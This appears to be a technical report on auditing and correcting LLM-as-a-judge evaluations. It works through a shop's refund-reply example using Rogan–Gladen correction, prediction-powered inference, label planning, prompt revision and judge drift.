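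In *MeditronFO*, for example, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians almost equally well on HealthBench's consensus criteria. But when both graded an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, there, Gemma gave it a score 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, Gemma seems to have been the more lenient grader. The two graded separately generated responses, but *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the graders because even its low-effort run outscored OpenAI's high-effort run on those two sets.

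Mistakes also partly cancel out when several people share the work. If one colleague is strict about sale items and another is lax, their errors pull the score in different directions, but a single judge that is lax about sale items will be lax on all 4,000 replies. Both replacement tests measure whether a judge can stand in for one member of a group, not whether it can replace the whole group.

### When the labels are wrong

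A judge's agreement with human labels is only as informative as those labels are accurate. Omar and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels, to check whether their test picked accurate judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, and here they were right 94% of the time. But if the judge and the people make the same mistake, comparing their labels won't reveal it.

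When the shop rechecks its human labels, the reviewer should look at the 24 replies on which the judge and the humans disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed, without knowing which are which. A review limited to disagreements can only move the labels towards the judge. Suppose the policy shows that 4 of the 16 "wrong" replies the judge passed were in fact correct. The true negative rate would rise from 24 / 40 to 24 / 36, or 0.67. But there may also be 4 wrong replies among the 152 that both passed, and including them would bring the rate back to 24 / 40.

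### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a jacket, without saying whether they bought it on sale. The assistant answers "30 days" and leaves out the rule for sale items. One colleague could pass the reply because nothing in the question suggests a sale item, and another could fail it because the answer depends on whether the jacket was on sale. A careful person might consider both verdicts reasonable.

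*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater may accept more than one answer, which differs from ordinary disagreement between raters. Most audits still force each person to choose one answer, so they partly measure how people and judges break ties.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 replies could reasonably pass or fail, and the human labelers happen to pass all of them. Judge A fails these 20 but is right on the other 80. Judge B passes the 20 but gets 10 of the clear replies wrong. B agrees with the labelers on 90 replies and A on only 80, although A never gave an unreasonable verdict.

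Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, and comparing these sets. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by ordinary agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by their method. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, the judge that was best at flagging toxic text ranked seventh of eight by ordinary agreement. However, the researchers only had people's single choices, and simulated which other answers they would have accepted, so the experiments show that the effect could be large, but not how large it is in practice.

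The simplest remedy is to write down how to resolve such cases. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition, such as "choose this if both yes and no are reasonable". The shop could instead add a rule to its rubric that the reply must cover both possibilities if the customer doesn't say whether the item was in the sale. If a team has a large set of single-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of answer on a small share of the items and estimate the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as full data.

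### Whether the result carries over

An audit applies only to the criterion, the people and the kind of output it covered. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on pictures of skin lesions, every model tested could replace a person on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. So a shop that has validated its judge on refunds knows little about how well it grades politeness. The HealthBench audit has a similar limit, because it covered 34 shared criteria, but most conversations also have criteria of their own.

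Groups of people can also differ in their ratings. Omar and colleagues used a set of conversations that people from various backgrounds had rated for safety. Four models passed the test when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. This matters more for judgments about what is offensive or harmful than for a refund policy, which is the same for every customer.

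The outputs can also change, which is called distribution shift. If the shop switches its assistant to a new model, the wrong time limits that the judge used to catch may disappear, leaving subtler mistakes that it tends to miss. The judge's agreement with people would then fall even though neither the judge nor its prompt had changed. The old audit can't detect this, so the shop needs to label a fresh sample of replies after every major change to the assistant.

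## Correcting the reported score for the judge's errors

In the audit, the judge passed 84% of the replies and people passed 80%. Suppose that a month later the judge grades 2,000 new replies and passes 73% of them. Nobody has labelled these, so the shop has to work out the true pass rate from the judge's. If the judge still passes 95% of correct replies and 40% of wrong ones, the true rate is 60%, not the 69% the shop would get by subtracting the same four points.

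The judge's pass rate is biased because it includes wrong replies that the judge missed and leaves out correct ones that it failed. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the judge's pass rate, and TPR and TNR its true positive and true negative rates. Then

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

With the audited rates, the reported score is p = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ) = 0.40 + 0.55θ. An assistant that got every reply wrong would still score 40%, and one that got every reply right would score 95%.

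*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge's score equals the true pass rate only when that rate is (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is 89% for the shop. The score is too high when the true pass rate is below this value and too low when it is above. Grading more replies doesn't remove this error.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

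Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates correct replies from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often. The shop's judge has a J of 0.55.

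An observed 84% corrects to (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 80%, which matches the audit. An observed 73% corrects to 0.33 / 0.55 = 60%, so an 11-point drop in the judge's score reflects a 20-point drop in the share of correct replies. Improvements shrink in the same way, so a new version of the assistant that is ten points better will look only 5.5 points better.

The formula can also produce impossible rates. If the judge passed 97% of a batch, the corrected rate would be 104%. Teams usually cap such values at 100%, but a result far outside the possible range suggests that the audited error rates don't fit the new batch.

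For judges that give more than two scores, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table showing, for each true score, how often the judge gives each possible score. In a simulation of 1,000 papers graded on a six-step scale, the judge overused the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. But a six-step scale has many more error rates to estimate than a pass-or-fail verdict, so it needs many more labels.

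### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The correction combines three estimates, and an error in any of them carries over to θ. A small error in p changes θ by 1/J times as much, an error in TNR by (1 − θ)/J, and an error in TPR by −θ/J. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the variance of its estimate gives

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

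where n is the number of judged replies, m₀ the number of labelled replies that are truly wrong, and m₁ the number that are truly correct. For the shop, the three terms in the square brackets are:

| Estimate | Based on | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 2,000 judged replies | 0.00010 | 8% |
| True negative rate | 40 wrong replies | 0.00096 | 82% |
| True positive rate | 160 correct replies | 0.00011 | 9% |

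They add up to 0.00117. Dividing by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.2 points, so the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 48% to 72%. Without the correction, the shop would have reported 73% with an interval of 71% to 75%, which is narrow but well above 60%.

Judging ten times as many replies would narrow the corrected interval only from ±12.2 points to ±11.7. Raising the number of labelled wrong replies from 40 to 160 would narrow it to ±7.5.

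Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval for small samples. It adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar adjustment to the judge's pass rate, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. The shop's interval becomes about 46% to 71%. In their simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, adjusted intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near the one value at which the raw score is right.

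Both formulas assume the judged items are independent, which they may not be if several replies come from one conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling. In that study, GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. To get an interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new error rates to reflect the limited number of human labels, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The shop could resample whole conversations in the same way.

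The shop can be more certain about the drop than about the new level. When two batches share the same error rates, TNR cancels out of the numerator, so the difference is the change in p divided by J. That gives 0.11 / 0.55 = 20 points. If the judge graded 2,000 replies each time, the interval for the drop is roughly 13 to 27 points. The assistant has almost certainly become worse, even though its true pass rate could be from about 48% to 72%.

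### Dividing labels between correct and wrong replies

Since most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 wrong replies, a different mix of labels would help. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best mix:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR))

For the batch with a 73% pass rate, this ratio is 1.05. Splitting the 200 labels into 102 wrong and 98 correct replies would narrow the interval from ±12.2 points to ±9.1. The researchers suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten replies of each kind, to get rough error rates for the formula.

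But if 20% of replies are wrong, finding 102 wrong ones by random sampling means labelling about 510 replies. The rule is most useful for a team that already has outputs with known labels, or that can find more failures by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results.

### When human labels alone are more precise

If the shop can label 200 of the new replies, it should consider ignoring the judge. At a true pass rate of 60%, the human labels alone would give an interval of ±6.8 points, much narrower than the ±12.2 from the corrected score.

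Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of labels directly. With very many judged outputs and a fairly large number of labels, this happens when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × TNR(1 − TNR) + θ × TPR(1 − TPR)] / J²

A judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.60 doesn't meet this condition at any pass rate. If the two rates are equal, both must be at least 0.85. If both are 0.90, the correction is more precise for true pass rates between 17% and 83%.

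None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

A corrected score can have a wide interval. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, estimates what share of certain poor job recommendations the company could fix with information its system could already represent. A model classified about 4,000 records, and people reviewed about 100 of them. Correction raised the model's estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with an interval of 47.9% to 85.3%. If the reviewed records were a simple random sample, the human labels alone would have given an interval of roughly ±9 points, about half as wide.

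The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore that a team can reuse an old audit. The shop can correct this month's score without labelling anything new, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### Prediction-powered inference

When people label a random sample of the same batch that the judge grades, a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of both. It takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

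θ = p_unlabelled − (p_labelled − h_labelled)

Here h is the human pass rate. If the judge passed 85% of the unlabelled replies, and the judge and humans passed 84% and 80% of the labelled ones, the estimate would be 0.85 − (0.84 − 0.80) = 81%. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ = h_labelled + λ × (p_unlabelled − p_labelled)

With λ = 0 this is just the human pass rate, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even with a biased judge, so a team can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. For n unlabelled and m labelled replies, that value is

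λ = [n / (n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

For the shop, it is 0.60. The table compares the methods for a batch with a true pass rate of 80%, using 200 random human labels and 2,000 other replies that only the judge has graded.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other standard method does better than PPI++ with the best λ.

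They then tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, using a random 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost useless. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++'s were 27 to 30. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. Their J was only 0.14 to 0.46, which left PPI++ little information to use.

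PPI loses its advantage when the labels come from an older batch. Subtracting four points from the new 73% to get 69% was ordinary PPI with last month's labels, and it was wrong by nine points because the average error depends on the share of wrong replies, which had doubled from 20% to 40%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works because it requires only that TPR and TNR stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but PPI's did not, when the true pass rate was 50% in the new data and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled data.

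The shop should use PPI++ when it has labels from the batch it is reporting on, and the Rogan–Gladen correction when it has to rely on an earlier audit.

### Planning the number of human labels

How many labels PPI++ saves depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for cases where the judge grades far more items than people do, which is that the number of labels needed falls by about R². A team can calculate R² from the audited rates:

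R² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

For the shop, this is 0.16 × 0.3025 / 0.1344 = 0.36, so the judge saves about 36% of the labels. A judge with both rates at 0.90 would save 53% at the same pass rate.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, covers the case where the number of judged items is limited. If a study would need n* labels without a judge, and the judge grades N items in total, the variance formula in the paper rearranges to

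n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

To estimate an 80% pass rate to within five points, the shop would need 246 labels without a judge, or 161 if the judge also graded all 4,000 of a week's replies. To estimate it to within three points, the shop would need 683 labels without the judge, or 466 with it. Having the judge grade more replies can't reduce the number of labels below n*(1 − R²), where n is the number needed without a judge. For a margin of five points, that minimum is about 157.

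There may be a tighter limit when a judge grades a model as good as itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no correction method can save more than half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit doesn't necessarily apply to the shop, because a judge that has the refund policy in its prompt may be more accurate than an assistant that doesn't.

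Kim also suggests labelling more items where the judge predicts human labels poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 items, R² was 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best design needed 94 labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, whereas a poor division needed 195 for the same precision. But the saving over labelling both groups at the same rate is usually small. It reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely exceeded 2% for 0.6 and 0.3.

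All these plans depend on an estimate of R² from a pilot, and that estimate may be poor if the pilot has few failures. The team should also fix its sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Newer versions relax this assumption, but the formulas here do not.

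A team with very few labels can also limit the range of the estimated error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and both error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a range based on the labelled items. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the items into groups. Using separate error rates for items on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

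### Error rates that differ between systems

Comparing two assistants is riskier than scoring one, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Suppose the shop tests a new assistant that writes very short replies. It is correct 84% of the time, against 80% for the old one, but the judge passes only 85% of its correct replies, compared with 95% of the old one's. The judge's pass rate for the new assistant will be 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 77.8%. Correcting this with the old assistant's error rates gives (0.778 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 69%, so the new assistant appears 11 points worse when it is four points better. The raw scores, 77.8% for the new assistant and 84% for the old, already ranked them wrongly, and the correction nearly doubled the gap.

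Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler could check every verdict against the answer key. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

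| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because the formula used Qwen's error rates, it counted Gemma's correct answers as wrong when the judge had rejected them. The resulting 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the better model was worse. The ranking was also reversed with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, where the corrected difference was −21.8 points.

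Using separate error rates avoided the confidently wrong result but left an interval of −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated the lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 points narrowly missed the true value. None of the methods gave a good estimate with such a poor judge.

Fiedler derives the size of the bias from using system B's error rates to correct system A's score:

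bias = [θ_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (TNR_A − TNR_B)] / J_B

For the shop's new assistant, this is 0.84 × (−0.10) / 0.55, or −15 points. PPI++ still has this problem if all the labels come from one system. It would be unbiased for the other system only if λ were 1/J, which would turn it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between them, with intervals, before using the same error rates to correct both scores. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology, the team shouldn't use shared error rates. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify using them. On maths questions the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3 to 16 points.

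Comparing TPR and TNR separately is safer than comparing only J. If a judge passed ten points more of one system's correct replies and also ten points more of its wrong ones, J would be the same for both systems, but the shared correction would still favour that system by 18 points (0.10 / 0.55).

The check requires labeling replies from both systems, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid. For a one-off comparison, the shop should label a random sample of each assistant's replies and use PPI++ on each. Sharing makes more sense when a team expects to compare the same systems many times and has already shown that the judge treats them alike.

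### Changed material and judges near chance

The judge's error rates can also change for a single assistant. If a new underlying model makes subtler mistakes, TNR might fall from 0.60 to 0.40. If the true pass rate stayed at 80%, the judge would pass 88% of replies. The old correction would lower this only to 87%, so the shop would see a seven-point improvement that hadn't happened.

A change in what customers ask can have a similar effect even if the judge grades replies to each kind of question as accurately as before. In the weighted audit, the judge caught 50% of wrong replies about sale items and 75% of the others, or 60% overall. If questions about sale items doubled from 800 to 1,600 of the week's 4,000, the judge would catch 55% overall. The true pass rate would be 70%, but the old correction would give about 73%. The shop can avoid this error by correcting the score for each group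 separately and weighting the results by group size, as Lee and colleagues suggest, if it has enough labels in each group.

When J is close to zero, the correction greatly magnifies small errors in its inputs. With a J of 0.10, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate moves the corrected score by ten points. In simulations by Indeed, judges with a J of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 each classified 50,000 records. Estimates from the judge with a J of 0.80 stayed fairly close to the truth even with 100 human labels, while those from the judge with a J of 0.10 still varied widely with 1,000. In Fiedler's biology test, J for Gemma was only 0.09, and the Rogan–Gladen interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

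PPI++ handles a weak judge better because λ shrinks along with J, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. At that point, the team may as well report the human pass rate and work on getting a better judge.

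## Revising the prompt without fitting it to the labels

The shop's judge passes 40% of wrong replies, which is too many if staff rely on it to find them. If the shop reads the judge's mistakes and changes the prompt until they go away, the prompt can match the 200 labels without getting any better at grading next week's 4,000 replies. To avoid this, the shop should change the prompt only for reasons that would hold for any reply, and keep some labelled replies out of the process until the end.

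### Reading the disagreements

On the 200 development replies, prompt A passed 16 that people had failed and failed 8 that people had passed. Someone who knows the policy should read all 24 and decide whether the judge, the rubric or the human label is at fault. Suppose the result is this:

- **The judge is wrong in 11 cases.** Most of these replies count the 30 days from purchase, and the judge accepted them.
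- **The rubric is unclear in 9.** The reply leaves out the sale rule, and the customer didn't say whether the item was in the sale.
- **The label is wrong in 4.** Two passes should be fails, and two fails should be passes.

As in the audit, the rubric needs another rule wherever two colleagues read it differently. Missing context is another common problem, according to Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*. If the judge isn't given a photo that a customer attached, for example, rewording the prompt won't help.

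The team should then change one thing and rerun the judge on all 200 replies. It might add the sentence "The 30 days run from delivery, so a reply that gives any other starting date fails." Suppose this corrects eight verdicts and makes three correct ones wrong. If those three replies said "30 days after your parcel arrives", the judge has applied the new rule too literally, and the rule should allow other ways of saying "delivery". If they have nothing to do with dates, the cause may be noise, since about six verdicts change when the shop's prompt is rerun without edits. If the team had also changed the worked example, it wouldn't know which edit caused the new errors.

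Rerunning only the replies that the edit was meant to fix would miss such side effects, which can be large. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested prompts for ordinary tasks, not judge prompts, and checked the answers with simple scripts. Adding a set of generic rules raised Qwen 2.5 7B's passes from 4 to 22 out of 30 on extracting data in a strict format, but lowered them from 26 to 9 out of 30 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. Llama 3 8B's passes on the document questions rose from 19 to 22, which could be chance.

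Both models are small and old, and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about a current judge. But a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and a team that had tested only extraction would have adopted the rules.

### When the standard changes

Settling the nine unclear cases changes the rubric, and therefore which labels are correct. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade. Husain and Shankar give the example of an assistant that passes refund requests to staff, as the company's policy requires. A reviewer may realise only after reading several conversations that this frustrates customers. Husain and Shankar therefore advise reading outputs before writing a detailed rubric,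 because reviewers who start with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

Suppose the shop decides that a reply has to mention the sale rule whenever the customer doesn't say whether the item was in the sale. Fifteen development replies leave it out in this situation. People had passed ten and failed five, but all fifteen should now fail. If the shop kept the old labels, a judge that applied the new rule perfectly would lose five percentage points of measured agreement. The shop therefore has to relabel all fifteen, including those where the judge and the labeller had agreed, again without showing people the judge's verdicts.

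The human pass rate on these replies falls from 80% to 75%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The shop should grade a sample of last month's replies under the new rubric before comparing the two months' scores.

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality, which avoids long disputes. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* instead advises revising the rubric until several experts agree on what passes. The shop can combine these approaches by having two colleagues label independently and letting one of them settle any differences.

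### Example, development and held-out items

Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 outputs for each kind of failure and dividing them into three sets. Between 10% and 20% are examples that may appear in the prompt. Another 40% to 45% form the development set, on which the team can run the judge as often as it likes. The rest form the held-out set, which the team uses once, for a final check. Husain and Shankar would like the development and held-out sets each to contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails, which takes at least 133 labels in total. They treat an error as the "positive" case, so their true positive rate is what this report calls the true negative rate.

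An example in the prompt gives the judge the answer for that item, so a test that included the item would overstate the judge's accuracy. Development items have a weaker influence, even if none of them ever appear in the prompt. Each time the team keep a revision because it raised the development score, they favour wording that happens to suit those items, so after many rounds the prompt may do better on them than on new ones. Replies from the same conversation often share a mistake, so they should all go into one set.

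The shop's original 200 audit replies are no longer ideal for the final check. The team has already seen the judge's error rates on them, the new rule has made some labels out of date, and the sample includes few wrong replies. The shop should draw a new held-out sample and label it after the rubric is final, to avoid relabeling it.

### How much the best score exaggerates

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 development items, and each prompt is truly 80% accurate. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points, so some prompts will look better than others by luck. The expected best score is approximately

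best = a + c × √(a(1 − a) / n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here a is the true accuracy, n is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between two prompts' errors. The factor c is how many standard errors the largest of several random draws is above the mean, on average, and it is 1.87 for 20 draws. If the prompts' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the best score will be about 87.5%, although no prompt has a true accuracy above 80%.

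In practice, prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same hard items, which makes the effect smaller. The errors of the shop's prompts A and B, for example, have a correlation of 0.49. The table shows the expected best score among 20 equally good prompts.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy on 100 items (truly 80%) | True negative rate on 40 wrong replies (truly 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 74.5% |
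| 0.5 | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 64.6% |

The shop most wants to improve the true negative rate, but that rate is also the easiest to inflate because it depends on so few replies. The shop could try 20 revisions and see the rate rise from 0.60 to 0.70 without the judge getting any better.

Real prompts differ in quality, so the winner on the development set is usually one of the better ones, but its score there is too high. A single run on the held-out set gives an unbiased estimate. Using the held-out set a second time does limited harm. With 40 wrong replies and a correlation of 0.5 between the prompts' results, choosing the better of two equally good prompts would inflate the true negative rate by about three points. Choosing the best of ten would inflate it by about eight, and the held-out set would then be serving as another development set.

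A lower score on the held-out set doesn't prove that a team has overfitted its prompt. With 100 items in each set, a fall from 87.5% to 80% is only about 1.4 standard errors. Husain and Shankar note that the two sets may also differ in difficulty. If the team concludes that it has overfitted, they advise returning to development and reserving an untouched set for the next check.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

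An optimiser automates much of this loop. A language model typically proposes new versions of the judge prompt, the judge applies them to labelled items, and a program keeps the versions whose judgments agree best with the labels. According to Husain and Shankar, this can take hundreds or thousands of evaluations.

They recommend reading some disagreements by hand first, because an optimiser may reword the prompt when the problem is missing context or bad labels. The optimiser can also improve the judge only on kinds of failure that the labels contain. Trying more candidate prompts also increases the selection effect. The best of 200 prompts that are all truly 80% accurate would score about 88% on 100 items, even if the prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.5.

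Netflix combines automatic prompt revision with human approval. Its judges grade hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week of why a viewer might like a show (*Judges as a Lifecycle*). According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese article on Netflix's own blog post, one model rewrites the judge's rubric when the judge makes a mistake. Another model compares the judge's reasons for failing an explanation with people's written reasons. A person has to approve each change to the rubric before it takes effect, and the team can quickly restore the previous version.

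Checking the judge's reasons helps guard against fitting the prompt to the labels. If the shop's judge fails a reply with the wrong time limit because of its tone, the verdict matches the label, but the judge will probably accept the same mistake in a friendlier reply. Netflix's post gives no figures for the effect on viewing, so it is better evidence of how a large company runs its judges than of how well the method works.

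### Judge drift and PromptOps

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated optimisation can keep a judge in agreement with people over time. When a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard as the graded material changes, this is called "judge drift" in the paper. The test material came from 600 German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

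The judge graded a stream of 500 conversation turns from 1 to 5. After each turn, the system received the average of three human ratings. At turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an optimiser could revise the prompt using only the turns so far. The judge used each new prompt only on later turns, so the results don't come from turns that had shaped the prompt. The researchers measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the average human rating.

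They ran two judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B, with five optimisers:

- **GEPA** has a model reflect on the judge's past results and propose revisions. It keeps candidates that do well on different groups of items.
- **SIMBA** adds a rule to the prompt or updates its examples at each step.
- **Rubric synthesis** changes only the rubric. A stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one, and the best of these or the current rubric stays.
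- **Simulated annealing** adds, removes or replaces one example at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.
- **The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE)** also selects examples, using a statistical model of which sets are likely to work.

The researchers first screened 23 configurations, including some that ran several optimisers in sequence. With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, SIMBA followed by rubric synthesis had the lowest error, about 0.48. With Gemma as the judge, a medium-sized version of SIMBA reached 0.50, and a larger version used 40% more tokens without reducing the error. Only two configurations, both versions of rubric synthesis, offered an efficient trade-off between error and cost for both judges. The researchers ran each configuration only three times, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

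In the main test, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The researchers kept six configurations per judge and used three types of stream. The table shows how much some of the configurations reduced the error on one type of stream, compared with the original prompt. A negative figure means the revised prompt did worse.

| Judge and optimiser | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After the next revision (266–417) | After the last revision (418–500) |
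|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rubric synthesis | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT, SIMBA then rubric synthesis | 57.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 34.0% |
| Gemma, rubric synthesis | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma, SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, TPE | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Before the shift, 10 of the 12 configurations had cut the error by more than half on these streams. A team that starts with a careful prompt may see smaller gains, because the original prompt for bias told the judge to "assign a 1-5 score relative to the others" even though the judge saw only one response at a time.

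Across all streams, every configuration lost some of its advantage over the original prompt just after the shift. By the end, all were again better than the original prompt, though most didn't return to their earlier level. The worst result came from rubric synthesis with GPT-5.4 nano on another type of stream. It had reduced the error by 55% before the shift, but afterwards its error was 78% higher than the original prompt's, and after the next revision it was 106% higher. Over the whole stream, leaving the prompt alone would have worked slightly better.

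Kleinkop and colleagues think the optimised rubrics may have become too specialised to the earlier material, but their experiments don't establish this. The choice of development items may also have slowed recovery. By default, each revision used the items since the last revision to write new prompts and the batch before that to choose between them. At turn 265, the batch used for choosing came entirely from before the shift, so the optimiser selected prompts for material that no longer resembled the stream. A team that revises its judge after a change should include new items in its development set.

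The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns passed a threshold, using GPT-5.4 nano and two optimisers, rubric synthesis and GEPA. The most responsive setting, which averaged the last 20 turns and had a threshold of 0.4, lowered the overall error of rubric synthesis from 0.53 to 0.47. GEPA's error fell to 0.49 from either 0.55 or 0.59, as the paper gives both figures. Both averages are still above 0.4, so this setting must often have triggered revisions when nothing unusual had happened. Some of the gain may come from revising more often rather than from better timing.

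These results depend on ideal feedback, as Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge. The system received human ratings for every turn without delay, and a team that had those wouldn't need a judge. The shop might label 50 replies a week, some of them wrongly, and wait days for the results. PromptOps is good evidence that revision can restore much of a judge's accuracy after a shift, but it doesn't show how quickly a team with few labels could do this.

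### When to audit again, and what to record

An audit result is out of date when something it depended on has changed. What the shop has to redo depends on the change.

| Change | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The provider replaces the version the shop was using | Run the new judge on replies whose labels are still valid |
| Rubric or policy | Sale items become refundable | Relabel every reply the change affects, then rerun the judge |
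| Population of replies | The assistant gets a new underlying model, or questions about sale items double | Label a fresh sample |
| Harness (the software around the judge) | A new parser, a different temperature, or several replies per call | Rerun the judge on replies whose labels are still valid |

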